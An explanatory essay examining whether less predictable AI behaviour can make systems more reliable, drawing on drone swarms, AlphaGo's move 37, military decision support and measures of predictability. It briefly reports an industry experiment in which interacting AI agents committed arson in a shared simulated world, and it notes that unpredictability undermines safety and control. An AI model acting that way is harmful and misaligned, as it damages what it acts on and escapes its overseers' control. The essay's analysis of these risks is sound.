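# Can less predictable AI behaviour make a system more reliable?

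## The terms, and the drone swarm that raised the question

Armed forces, standards bodies and engineers want artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be predictable and reliable. A system is predictable if people can foresee its behaviour, and reliable if they can depend on it. It can have one quality without the other, although lists of principles tend to print the two side by side as if they were the same. Some writers argue that an AI system may become more reliable as a whole while its single actions become harder to predict. Others reply that people cannot explain, trust or control what they cannot foresee. A third group thinks that both are right, one about the parts and the other about the whole.

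Daniel Trusilo, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen, applied the question to drone swarms in a 2022 post for the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*. A swarm is a group of robots or software agents that coordinate by local interaction, without a central controller. His example was the Hunter 2-S, a drone that its maker, Halcon, advertises as able to coordinate with others of its kind.

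As such a swarm approaches a defended target, communications may fail, and nobody on the ground has a clear view of events. The drones divide the work among themselves in ways no one specified beforehand, so an officer watching one drone cannot tell whether it will press on, circle or turn back. The swarm as a whole may still reach its objective more reliably because, in Trusilo's view, defenders find it harder to stop. Should the officer consider the swarm more trustworthy or less?

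Trusilo recounts that a 2020 assessment of four robotic systems, using a method for judging their ethical risks, left open how to deal with emergent behaviour. This is behaviour of a whole that arises from the interactions of its parts and is hard to foresee from the parts alone, such as the complex underground structure that thousands of ants build. Trusilo's drone swarm is a scenario based on a manufacturer's claims rather than a trial, and he says only that the benefit "could" happen. Imani and Lan, in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, say this kind of distributed autonomy is becoming the dominant architecture for systems of several uncrewed aircraft. Finabel's *The Interconnectedness of AI Systems* (2025) still leaves the military question open, describing emergent behaviour as both a possible gain in operational effectiveness and a possible source of unintended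 consequences.

### Four terms and their rival definitions

Most of the vocabulary comes from two documents. The first is the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). Its definitions also appear in *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the committee behind the standard. The second is *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is now revising the framework.

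| Term | Standard 22989, as reproduced by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | NIST | Working meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | a property that "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output" | no definition in this chapter | how well an observer can say in advance what a system will do, or how things will turn out |
| Reliability | "property of consistent intended behaviour and results" | ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions" | how dependably a system does what people require of it, under stated conditions and over a stated period |
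| Robustness | ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances" | ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances" | how well a system keeps performing when its inputs, surroundings or own parts change, fail or come under attack |
| Explainability | ability to express the important factors behind a result "in a way that humans can understand" | "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" | how far people can get the reasons or causes of what a system did, in a form they can understand |

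The ISO/IEC definition of reliability requires consistent behaviour as well as consistent results, whereas under NIST's an item only has to perform as required. A swarm that always reaches its objective, but by a different path on every mission, is reliable by NIST's definition. It is reliable by the ISO/IEC definition only if "behaviour" means the behaviour of the whole swarm. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "reliable" means. This report follows NIST's definition, because one that required uniform behaviour would settle the question before any look at the evidence.

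That evidence is usually a track record. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022), a glossary developed from a survey of international experts, defines reliability as a capacity an AI system has demonstrated in previous performance on the same task. Such a record covers only the conditions in which the system has been used.

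*Survey of Trustworthy AI* (2023) distinguishes reliability, which is consistent performance under known, standard conditions, from robustness, which is normal function across a broad range of conditions, including unexpected ones. Standards documents disagree on how the two are related. According to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), one ISO/IEC draft lists robustness as part of reliability, while an ISO/IEC technical report and a 2021 draft of standard 22989 list reliability as part of robustness. It is safer to treat them as separate properties. Trusilo claims both for the swarm, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For example, a swarm that copes well with the loss of three drones may still miss its target in calm weather when nobody is shooting at it.

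Standards bodies disagree about which question explainability should answer. ISO and IEC intend it to answer "why", while NIST uses it for "how" and calls the "why" interpretability. The working meaning of explainability here covers both. Explaining behaviour is different from predicting it, because people can often explain an accident that none of them could have foreseen.

### Predicting acts and predicting outcomes

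Doyle and colleagues associate predictability with the question "what will the system do?" They distinguish it from reliability because a system can fail predictably. For example, a car-park camera that cannot read snow-covered number plates fails every snowy morning, and the attendant knows it will. A system can also succeed unpredictably. A delivery program may send its vans by a different route each day, using more traffic data than any dispatcher could take in, and still deliver every parcel by noon.

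The dispatcher cannot foresee the routes but can foresee the deliveries, so "predictable" has two meanings here. Predictability of acts is how well an observer can say in advance what a system will do, and predictability of outcomes is how well the observer can say whether it will succeed, fail or cause harm. A system's acts can also be predictable when its outcomes are not. For example, observers may know that a trading program buys the same share at nine each morning but not whether it will make money.

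Researchers use "predictable" in different senses. In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), it refers to outcomes, meaning how far people can anticipate indicators such as performance and safety, for anything from a single user's query to a whole "ecosystem" of AI systems and users. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues use the word more narrowly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They study AI agents, which are systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction, and they call an agent predictable if its stated confidence is a good guide to its success. When an agent reports 80% confidence, it should succeed 80% of the time.

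How predictable a system is depends on who is predicting it. Dolgov, Kaltenbach and colleagues describe a model of trust in a 2017 chapter listed by Taylor & Francis. In their model, an operator predicts what the system will do, with some level of confidence, and then compares the prediction with what the system did. An engineer who built the machine and a passer-by would predict its behaviour with different accuracy.

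Consistency, a related idea, is how similar a system's results or actions are when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues make the same distinction here, measuring outcome consistency (whether the agent succeeds or fails alike on each attempt) separately from trajectory consistency (whether it takes similar steps). Across 15 models, they found that agents chose much the same types of action from run to run but varied the order. Unlike the delivery program, these agents also had inconsistent outcomes, so varying the steps does not by itself make results dependable.

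### The micro level and the macro level

Much of the argument depends on a contrast between a micro level and a macro level, which people draw in at least three ways.

A single drone is the micro level and the swarm is the macro level. Behaviour can differ between the two levels, and the difference can be harmful or beneficial. Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* reports on research into systems in which each agent may behave as designed while the group develops behaviour that affects large parts of infrastructure or society.

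Elsewhere the contrast is between a single act and a long-run record. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study with people who work with such systems, calls this difficulty the "8 out of 10 correct" problem, in which outputs may be right most of the time but nobody knows which ones are wrong without a reliable check. By the interviewees' own standard, that makes the system untrustworthy. Users cannot act on any single answer without checking it, even when the system's overall record is good.

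The remaining use contrasts a single run with an average over repeated runs of the same task. Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistent an agent's results are across such runs. They run each task several times, take the success rate *p* for that task, and average (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. The score is 1 if every task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of all runs. Agent A always solves eight tasks out of ten and never solves the other two, so it scores 1. Agent B has an 80% chance on every task, so it scores 0.6², or 0.36. A user can learn which two tasks not to give A, but B may fail on any task. If B has to do one task five times without failing, its chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, provided the runs are independent.

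A system can be at the macro level in one of these senses but not in the others. A swarm on a mission is at the macro level because it is a group, but the mission is also a single act and a single run. A swarm with a high success rate over a hundred exercises can still fail disastrously on its next mission. Trusilo holds that the verdict depends on the level at which one assesses the system, and mainly has the levels of the drone and the swarm in mind. Anyone who calls a system "reliable at the macro level" therefore needs to say which sense of "macro" they mean.

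### Four sources of unpredictability

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes earlier autonomous systems as relatively predictable because they followed a known set of rules. Today's systems can be less predictable in several ways, which affect outcomes differently.

Designers sometimes add randomness on purpose. A security robot that picks one of three patrol routes at random each night follows what game theorists call a mixed strategy, a rule for choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Not even the designer can predict tonight's route, but the designer knows the exact probability of each route and can check beforehand that all three are safe. Deliberate randomness is easy to confuse with unintended noise. Rabanser and colleagues turned off random sampling in the models that allowed it, so that any remaining variation would come from elsewhere,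 such as rounding differences in the arithmetic or changing load on the servers.

Interaction among many parts is harder to analyse, because there may be no list of the possible results, let alone their probabilities. Trusilo's swarm is mainly an example of this. Another example is an experiment by the company Emergence, which put AI agents built on different models into one shared world. The trade publication Verdict quotes the company's head, Nitta, as saying agents that behaved predictably in isolation became less predictable among agents built on other models. In one case, an agent voted to remove itself and its partner after both had committed arson. This is the company's account of its own work, and Nitta was arguing against relying on such agents alone, so it serves better as an illustration than as a measurement.

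A system can also be hard to predict because it is more skilled than the observer. A beginner at chess cannot predict a strong chess program's next move; if he could, he would play as well as the program. But he can be nearly certain that he will lose. The system's skill makes its actions harder to predict and the outcome easier to predict, as long as it is pursuing the goal that people think it is. A grandmaster would find the same moves less mysterious. Trusilo quotes Ash Carter, a former US Secretary of Defense, who said that AI algorithms in general make inferences that humans cannot make quickly, have not recognised, or perhaps never would.

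Finally, a system may continue to train incrementally while it is in operation, which ISO/IEC call continuous learning. A spam filter that retrains on whatever its users mark as junk may block in June a newsletter that it let through in January. The change may be an improvement, or it may be part of a slow drift from the designers' original intentions, which PANELFIT's *Reliability and reproducibility* gives as a reason to document a system's initial assumptions. Either way, the track record loses some of its value, because the filter has changed since it was tested in January.

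## The view that less predictable behaviour can make a system more reliable

People who hold this view claim that a system free to act in ways nobody planned can succeed more often than one confined to a plan. Some of them consider the surprises a drawback worth accepting. Others think the surprises help the system succeed.

### The argument from the drone swarm

Trusilo's case for the swarm takes up only a few sentences of his Lieber Institute post. He expects the way a swarm uses its drones in real fighting to be "innovative and, therefore, unpredictable". Written out in steps, the argument runs:

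1. In real fighting, the drones in a swarm will act in new ways.
2. New ways of acting are hard to foresee.
3. An opponent who cannot foresee what each drone will do finds the swarm harder to stop.
4. A swarm that is harder to stop reaches its objective more often.
5. So less predictable drones can make a more reliable swarm.

Step 4 holds only if the new behaviour does not add failures of its own. Suppose a swarm flies 100 missions, fails on 30 because of air defences and on 10 because of its own faults, and succeeds on 60. If freer behaviour halves the failures due to defences and changes nothing else, the swarm succeeds on 75. If the improvising drones also collide or pick the wrong target on 20 of those 75, it succeeds on only 55. Finabel, citing work that Trusilo published in 2023, gives an example of an added failure: a reconnaissance swarm that suddenly loses communications might turn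 aggressive and start an unintended fight. In his earlier post, Trusilo also calls this kind of unpredictability "both a strength and a vulnerability".

Step 3 is also less secure than it looks, because swarms are hard to stop for reasons other than unpredictability. Finabel mentions simultaneous attacks from several directions, decoys and jamming. A defender who knew the whole attack plan in advance could still run out of missiles. A swarm's success is therefore weak evidence that its unpredictability helped.

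*FlyAI* (2024) relies almost entirely on step 3. It describes feeding a living fly's responses into an AI system's decisions. Hackers have sometimes worked out how a system behaves by finding the seed of its random-number generator, which is the starting value that fixes all its later "random" numbers. Nobody can copy a fly in this way, so the system may be harder for an attacker to predict. This reasoning applies only to attackers and gives no reason to think that the system's decisions are good.

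### Written rules and learned behaviour

Kartik Hosanagar's argument for less predictable behaviour applies even when a system has no opponent. In a Founding Fuel excerpt from his book *A Human's Guide to Machine Intelligence*, he compares two ways of building a program. If programmers write explicit rules for a carefully controlled setting, they will know what the program will do, but it will fail on problems that the rules do not cover. If they let the program learn from messy real-world data, it will cope with more problems but also surprise them. Hosanagar calls this the "predictability-resilience paradox", where "resilience" means something close to robustness.

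A program that sorts customer letters by a written rule might send every letter containing the word "refund" to the billing department. It would then miss the customer who writes "I want my money back". A program that has learned from 100,000 old letters will probably send that letter to billing, but it may also make mistakes that nobody expected, such as sending billing a letter about a battery that will not charge.

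Hosanagar compares such programs to children, who follow some rules but also pick up skills by watching other people and find their own way of putting on a coat. He thinks a capacity to surprise is central to a child's normal development, although it makes children harder to handle. He also sees a double standard, because people cannot always find out why a pilot pulled the control wheel in turbulence or why a doctor decided against a blood test, yet most of them refuse to accept the same ignorance about a computer's decision.

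If Hosanagar is right, learning from varied data enables a program to cope with more cases but also makes it harder for people to predict. That is a reason to tolerate unpredictability in a program that has proved robust, but not to add more, since the robustness comes from the learning. Training on messy data does not guarantee robustness, which has to be tested under changed conditions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decision-making, describes models that are unpredictable without being robust. They invent facts, repeat misinformation and find patterns where none exist, particularly after training on noisy or overly broad data or when operating conditions are new. The research it cites for these faults dates from 2024 or earlier, so it cannot show how often current models have them.

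### AlphaGo's move 37

Hosanagar's main example comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround the most territory. A typical position offers about 250 possible moves and a game lasts about 150, so no computer can check every line of play. AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, learned first from about 30 million moves by expert players and then from games against itself. During a match it searched only the promising moves and picked the one most likely to lead to a win.

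In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who held 18 world titles. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where players would not normally play in that position. One commentator thought the move was a mistake. Lee left the room briefly and took nearly fifteen minutes to reply. Fan Hui, a European champion whom AlphaGo had already beaten, at first thought the move was bad, but said afterwards that it had made all the earlier stones work together. Hassabis (2026), the head of DeepMind, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one.

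After the match, Google reported that a human would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37. AlphaGo calculated this figure, according to an account on Google Arts & Culture. It is an estimate of how unusual the move was for a person, not of how hard AlphaGo was to predict. A second copy of AlphaGo, given the same position and enough time, would probably have found the same move.

*Perceived System Predictability* (2026), which develops a scale for how predictable a system feels to its users, distinguishes epistemic from aleatory predictability. In the theory of uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and aleatory uncertainty from chance. The spectators in Seoul were surprised because they knew less about the position than AlphaGo did, while the fly's unpredictability comes from something closer to chance.

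A move's rarity also doesn't show whether it is good. A professional would almost never play most of the 250 possible moves in a position, because they waste a turn or lose stones. A program that picked moves at random would surprise the commentators and lose every game. The machine can also lose to a surprising move. Google gave the same odds of 1 in 10,000 for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win.

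Move 37 is a poor example of Hosanagar's paradox. Go has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board, so it has little in common with messy real-world data. The move shows that skill and surprise can occur together, but not whether AlphaGo would have coped with a change in the rules.

### Where "unpredictable brilliance" comes from

The philosopher Thomas Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, calls the quality of that move "unpredictable brilliance". The move was brilliant because it proved decisive, and unpredictable because hardly any human would have played it and even the experts watching did not foresee its effect. Simpson thinks human players would probably have rejected the move even if an AI system had recommended it.

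He traces such moves to several sources. One is practice. AlphaGo Zero, a later version, played 4.9 million games against itself and then beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to none. Over that many games, a program can try kinds of move that people gave up on long ago and keep the ones that work. Another source is the goal set by the designers, who built AlphaGo to maximise its chance of winning and ignore the margin. It would therefore choose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a large one. People tend to treat a large lead as a safe one, and AlphaGo could do better when that rule of thumb fails.

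Simpson also cites speed, precision and indifference to danger. OpenAI Five, a program that controlled whole teams in the video game Dota 2, beat professional teams with faster and better coordinated attacks. In a series of simulated dogfights, an AI pilot beat a human five to nil. It strongly preferred to shoot while the two aircraft flew straight at each other, which is so dangerous that air forces forbid it in training. Simpson adds that simulator results may not carry over to real combat. He says machine "cognition" becomes truly "alien" when a program has learned its own methods and people can no longer inspect them.

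Most of these advantages would remain even if the opponent could predict what the program would do. In the dogfights, the clearest case, the human side had good reason to expect the head-on attack after a fight or two, and it still lost all five. People are surprised because learned methods are opaque, but that opacity doesn't explain why the program wins.

Simpson sees some advantage in surprise itself, because he expects counter-intuitive decisions to unbalance an enemy. His poker example fits this claim better than Go does. The program Libratus beat human players partly with betting tactics that most of them consider poor, and a poker player whose bets reveal his cards will lose money. Game theory studies when such concealment helps. Go has no hidden information, and a good move usually stays good even when the opponent expects it.

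The chess beginner would play as well as the program if he could foresee its moves. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) extends this argument to a superintelligence, which is by definition smarter than any person. The argument shows at most that people will fail to predict some of a more skilled system's decisions, since even a beginner can often see that a strong player is about to take back a queen. It also does not show that a system is skilled just because its behaviour is surprising. The paper treats this unpredictability as a problem for safety and control.

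### The commander's choice

Simpson writes mainly about military headquarters, where he expects AI systems to recommend courses of action to commanders. Many recommendations will match what a commander would have done anyway, or improve on it slightly, but he expects the largest advantage to come from the ones that look wasteful or dangerous.

In one of his examples, the system recommends sending a main battle tank into a town. Commanders would normally send infantry on foot, because soldiers hiding in buildings can easily destroy a tank. The system may have calculated that there is almost certainly no enemy infantry nearby, and that only a tank has the speed and firepower to dislodge the enemy from its unfinished positions on the far side of town. The commander cannot see those calculations. She can defend a refusal by the accepted rules of her profession, but she may throw away a decisive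 advantage. If she agrees and the system is wrong, she may lose the crew and the battle. Any such plan also moves risk from some of her soldiers to others, who may never find out.

According to Simpson, she can judge the proposal only by the system's general record, because the proposal contradicts the principles she would use to judge it on its merits. She will have trained with the system beforehand, and he accepts that this helps. But she won't have fought the real enemy in training, and the enemy keeps changing its methods once a war begins.

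A system's general record can also hide how often its surprising recommendations are wrong. Suppose that 95% of its past recommendations were right, and that nine out of ten were ordinary ones, of which 99% were right. Then only 59% of the surprising ones were right. A commander would be wrong to trust the tank plan because of the 95% figure. She needs a separate record for the surprising recommendations, which will be the rarest and the hardest to test.

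### Who answers for the result

Simpson argues that responsibility for a bad result falls mainly on the people and institutions that tested the system, authorised it and regulate its use, because it was their job, not the commander's, to establish how reliable it is. The commander makes the final decision, but she escapes blame as long as she follows the guidance on the system's use. By the same reasoning she earns no praise for a victory, and Simpson foresees a "post-heroic era of warfare".

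Simpson supports this with an imagined ship's gun that must hit 1,000 incoming targets in five seconds and fires only while an operator holds down a button. She formally approves every shot but has no time to judge any of them, and Simpson thinks it would be exploitative to hold her liable for a mistake. He thinks a surprising recommendation puts a commander in a similar position, even with plenty of time, because she cannot assess it. He also accepts that an innocent person might die without anyone being to blame, if the expected good of using the system was large enough to justify the risk. For lethal autonomous weapons, he requires the risk to non-combatants to be lower than without them, and as low as the technology allows.

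Simpson considers an objection from several bioethicists, who argue that even if an AI system diagnoses better than doctors, it may undermine patients' trust and their part in decisions about their treatment. He accepts this for medicine, where patients may choose a worse result in order to get an explanation. But soldiers on operations have no such choice, and their commander owes it to them to expose them to no more risk than the campaign requires. He concludes that if the military knows the system's plan will serve these ends better, the commander has a duty to follow it.

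That duty depends heavily on the word "knows". Simpson himself says that nobody can know beforehand whether a surprising plan is safer than the plans humans would have made. Nobody can know afterwards either, because the human plans were never tried. A long record could still show that following the system works better on average. The duty therefore needs evidence of a kind that Simpson says is hard to collect in war. Whether the law would also excuse the commander is a separate question.

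### Does new behaviour have to be unpredictable?

Trusilo's phrase "innovative and, therefore, unpredictable" joins two different properties. Behaviour is new compared with the past, and unpredictable to a particular observer. A new bus timetable is predictable if the city announces it a month ahead, while a coin toss is unpredictable without being new. Trusilo's inference from new to unpredictable is strongest when the observer forecasts from past behaviour, like a defender who has studied earlier attacks. But that defender also learns, and a new tactic may surprise him only once or twice, so a swarm that relies on surprise has to keep finding new tactics.

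Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, add a third property. They call a process "unprestatable" if nobody can say in advance even what its possibilities are. One of their main examples is the evolution of life, since nobody looking at the first cells could have listed feathers among the things to come. They hold that current AI systems are to some extent unpredictable but not unprestatable. Move 37 fits this description because a Go board has 361 points, and anyone could have listed them all before the game.

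Hassabis similarly says that true invention would mean creating a game as deep as Go, rather than a new strategy for playing it. A white paper from the van der Schaar Lab also finds that AI models can recombine ideas and search deeply within a defined problem, but have difficulty revising the problem itself. The paper suggests ways to change this, so the limit may be temporary.

The distinction gives some support to those who welcome unpredictable systems. If engineers can list what a system might do, they can block the dangerous options and let it choose unpredictably among the rest. This is easy for a Go program that can make only legal moves. It is harder for a drone swarm, because engineers can list the commands that one drone accepts, such as turn, climb or fire, but cannot inspect every way in which two hundred drones might combine those commands over a town.

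### The evidence the view needs

The view depends first on new behaviour doing more good than harm, which novelty alone does not guarantee. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, report that emergent effects range from minor deviations to catastrophic failures. They attribute these effects to a gap between the designers' goal for the whole system and the local version of it that guides each agent. For example, a drone rewarded for staying close to its neighbours may follow them away from the target.

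Surprise must also contribute something beyond skill, speed and numbers. A trial could measure this by flying the same swarm against two groups of defenders and giving one group a forecast of each drone's movements. Unpredictability would explain part of the swarm's success if the informed group stopped many more attacks, but not if both groups did equally badly. Neither Trusilo nor Simpson reports such a trial.

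The swarm also has to surprise the opponent rather than its own side. Imani and Lan argue that safe collective behaviour depends on the integrity of the agents' local information and coordination links, and they warn that adversaries are using AI too. An enemy who feeds the drones false positions could make the swarm unpredictable to its owner while knowing fairly well where it will go.

Finally, the record has to come from conditions like those the system will face. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* recommends asking whether a system is reliable for a given task in the hands of a particular user, instead of whether it is reliable in general. If the manufacturer's own crew flies a swarm successfully over a desert fifty times, an army learns little about how its conscripts will fare with the same swarm over a city, against defenders who have watched recordings of those flights.

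## The view that unpredictability undermines explanation and trust

An army that gives such a swarm to conscripts must tell them when to launch it, what to watch for and when to call it back. People who distrust unpredictable systems doubt that anyone could write those instructions, because if nobody can foresee what the drones will do, nobody can explain it either. They expect that commanders will be unable to tell which missions suit the swarm, operators will notice a mistake only after it has done damage, and courts will struggle to blame anyone for harm that no one could have foreseen. In their view, even a good record would not give people a sound reason to trust the swarm with its next mission.

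Much of this reasoning comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) describes a widely held demand that AI do what people expect and do it "for intelligible reasons". He treats these as two properties, predictability and understandability, and asks how much of each an AI weapon needs "in any given instance of use". The answer may differ between a mission over open sea and one over a town. *Mystery Machines*, UNIDIR's press release for the report, describes "significant ambiguity" about what the two words mean. According to Wood, who writes on AI in warfare, the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense both treat explainability as a key factor in using such systems responsibly.

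Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons policy, puts the steps in a different order. It argues that people need to understand a weapon well enough to keep control of it, because without that understanding they lose the ability to predict what it will do. This order is easier to defend, because understanding often helps people to predict. For example, a mechanic who knows that a brake cable is badly worn can predict that the brake will fail. But this does not mean that people who failed to predict an event cannot understand it.

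### Does "unpredictable" mean "unexplainable"?

Nobody can predict which ball a lottery machine will draw. Anyone can explain how the draw works and why it is fair, but there is no reason why the machine produced 17 rather than 18. A physicist might in principle trace every collision between the balls, but that would not tell a losing player anything useful.

People can sometimes explain what they could not predict. Fan Hui, for example, could explain afterwards what AlphaGo's unexpected move 37 had achieved. He explained why the move was good, but not what in AlphaGo's network led it to choose the move.

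People can also predict a system that they cannot explain. Suppose a hospital's program for reading X-rays marks every image from one old scanner as abnormal. The staff will expect this after a week, even if nobody finds out what in the images triggers it. *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, from the French data-protection authority CNIL, recommends studying how hard-to-explain systems behave without examining their inner workings. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, likewise note that someone could predict a system's performance from its past accuracy alone.

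The last case is a simple rule, such as a spam filter that lets every message through. Anyone can predict and explain what it does. But *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that when a program gives every item the same label, predicting where it fails is as hard as the original task. To know which messages the filter gets wrong, a user has to find the spam herself.

| Case | Can people foresee the act? | Can they explain the act? | Can they explain the general method? |
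|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery draw | No | No, since nothing favours one number | Yes |
| AlphaGo's move 37 | The spectators could not | Yes, afterwards | In outline |
| Program with a scanner fault | Yes | No | No |
| Filter that passes everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Predictability and explainability do not guarantee each other, although a large neural network often lacks both. Explanations given after the fact can also be wrong. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that language models can produce human-like explanations that are not the real ones, and CNIL warns that a misleading justification may lead a doctor to reject a correct suggestion.

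Even a true explanation of a failure may come too late to help. When a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* treats the main question as whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, and explaining it afterwards as secondary. People who distrust unpredictable systems can therefore give up the claim that unpredictability undermines explanation without losing much, because their points about when to use a system and when to step in depend on predicting what it will do.

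### Explaining a policy and explaining an act

The lottery and the filter each follow a policy, meaning a general rule or procedure that produces their acts, and people can explain that policy. But this explanation may not satisfy someone who asks about one act. Suppose a tax office checks one return in a hundred at random. It can easily explain that it chooses at random because cheats would exploit any pattern. If a taxpayer asks why the office chose her, the only true answer is that she was picked by chance.

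Most people would accept that answer about a tax check, but not about a refused loan. In 2019 Apple's credit card business refused a woman's request for more credit, although it had offered her husband 20 times her limit. INSEAD's *Does Making AI More Accurate Make It Harder to Understand?* recounts that company representatives reportedly told her "I don't know why" and blamed the algorithm. They couldn't explain the decision or the policy behind it. If they had been able to describe the policy, she would at least have known whether to suspect that it treated women differently.

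Kroll argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that people can always understand software at a higher level, through its design, goals, inputs, outputs and outcomes. This is a good defence of explaining policies. He also holds that people can always examine and explain a system's mechanisms, which is harder to accept for a network with billions of learned numbers. An engineer can print every number and still have nothing that a loan applicant or another engineer could use as a reason.

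*Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, based on interviews with 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, makes a similar distinction. It uses "traceability" for whether people can reconstruct a system's decisions, and "comprehensibility" for whether anyone still understands what the whole system does. Several interviewees worried about losing that understanding, because AI tools write code faster than engineers can read it and hidden bugs accumulate. A company could keep a perfect log of every decision and still not understand the system as a whole. None of the organisations had achieved full traceability either.

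Whether people are entitled to an explanation of each act is partly a legal question. Lawyers are still discussing it for weapons. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) examines whether an AI process can count as "discriminating" in an attack if nobody can explain its outcome.

### Does better performance cost explainability?

If explanations made systems much worse, people might reasonably do without them. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, define the supposed trade-off as the claim that, for some real-world tasks, raising a model's performance necessarily lowers its explainability, and vice versa. Even if this is true for some tasks, a bank cannot infer that it is true for its own.

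In the largest comparison cited here, researchers at INSEAD, a business school, and the University of Antwerp tested two kinds of model on nearly 100 standard datasets in which a program sorts cases into classes. "White box" models use a few rules or a short formula, which people can follow. "Black box" models may combine thousands of decision trees or, in deep learning, billions of parameters. For almost 70% of the datasets, in areas such as pricing, medical diagnosis and bankruptcy, a white box could replace a black box with no loss of accuracy. INSEAD also cites an earlier model for predicting loan defaults that was simple enough for an average bank customer to understand and gave up less than 1% in accuracy compared with its black-box equivalent.

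For the remaining 30% or so, the simpler model was somewhat less accurate. The researchers, who report their own results in a magazine article, say black boxes may be better for images, audio and video, and may sometimes be the only feasible option for generative AI. A drone that steers by camera falls into the first category. They recommend building the simple model first and using it as a benchmark, so that a company knows what it gains by giving up the explanation.

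The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for any given task, many models perform almost equally well, and that people can usually understand at least one of them. For high-stakes decisions, she would therefore build that model rather than train a black box and try to explain it afterwards, since the explanations may not reflect what the black box does.

Crook and colleagues agree that people often assume the trade-off too quickly, but they doubt that an understandable model exists for every task. Researchers spent decades on simpler methods for recognising images and processing language, and never got adequate results. Deep networks succeeded, probably because they pick up complicated combinations of details that nobody knows how to write down as rules. Crook and colleagues are also more hopeful about explaining black boxes. They cite a test of methods that highlight the parts of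 an image a network relied on, in which some, but not all, of the methods tracked the network properly.

This historical argument shows that people have not found simple models for these tasks, which is weaker than showing that none exist. The difference hardly matters to a company choosing a system today. An insurer with a table of customer records will often have no good reason to use a black box, but the maker of a camera-guided drone probably does.

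### Six self-driving systems

An explainable system may still fail without warning, so explainability isn't enough to decide when to use a system. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the most developed account of what else is needed. The paper describes six imaginary systems, A to F, that drive cars on roads that vary in how winding and foggy they are. All six have the same expected performance, 62.5%, but they fail under different conditions. A's performance depends on how winding the road is, B's on the fog, and C's and D's on both. If E and F have a pattern at all, a simple formula couldn't capture it.

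A passenger with system A can check the map and take the train when the road winds too much. With system F, neither the map nor the weather forecast helps her much with that decision, although the two cars have the same average.

The paper measures this difference by asking how well the best available predictor would do. For a single system with no memory of earlier trips, its definition comes down to

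*Q* = min E[*S*(*p̂*, *v*)]

Here *v* is how well a trip turned out, and *p̂* is a forecast made from facts about the task, the system and the user. *S* is a penalty for bad forecasts, and E is its average over all trips. The minimum runs over a fixed family of predictors with limited data, memory or computing power. *Q* measures the system's unpredictability, and it is zero if some predictor in the family is always right.

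When the outcome is either success or failure, *S* can be the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result. Suppose a passenger knows only that 62.5% of trips succeed. She forecasts 62.5% every time and scores 0.375², or 0.14, when the trip succeeds and 0.625², or 0.39, when it fails, which averages about 0.23. If system A fails exactly on the roads that wind more than a certain amount, a passenger who knows this can score 0.

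On this definition too, predictability depends on who is predicting. C and D look unpredictable to someone who considers only the road, but much less so to someone who also checks the fog. E might prove predictable with a better method. But real chance limits how accurate any forecast can be. If a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecast is 70% on every toss, which scores 0.21, and more computing power can't improve on that.

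A system that always fails also has a *Q* of zero. The paper therefore considers unpredictability together with performance. It proposes looking for a "validity envelope", the largest set of conditions in which the system performs at least as well as required and forecasts of its performance are accurate enough. For system A, the envelope would be the straighter roads, where people can depend on the car even though its overall record is poor. This fits NIST's definition of reliability as performance "under given conditions".

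None of this requires predicting the car's actions. The paper accepts that people often use AI because they want original output, and says that anticipating every step is impractical and may be undesirable. In one of its examples, a company uses a language model to write a marketing speech. The company wants the content to surprise people, but needs to know beforehand whether the speech will offend the audience or persuade them to buy the product. Someone who holds this view can accept a swarm of inventive drones, as long as somebody can predict which missions it will succeed on.

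Researchers have made forecasts of this kind for real systems. In a contest called the Animal-AI Olympics, AI agents had to find their way to a reward. Forecasting the most common result every time gave a Brier score of 0.453 (lower is better), and using the average success rate of all agents gave 0.248. A small model given the agent's identity and the reward's size, distance and position scored 0.154, without predicting the agents' routes.

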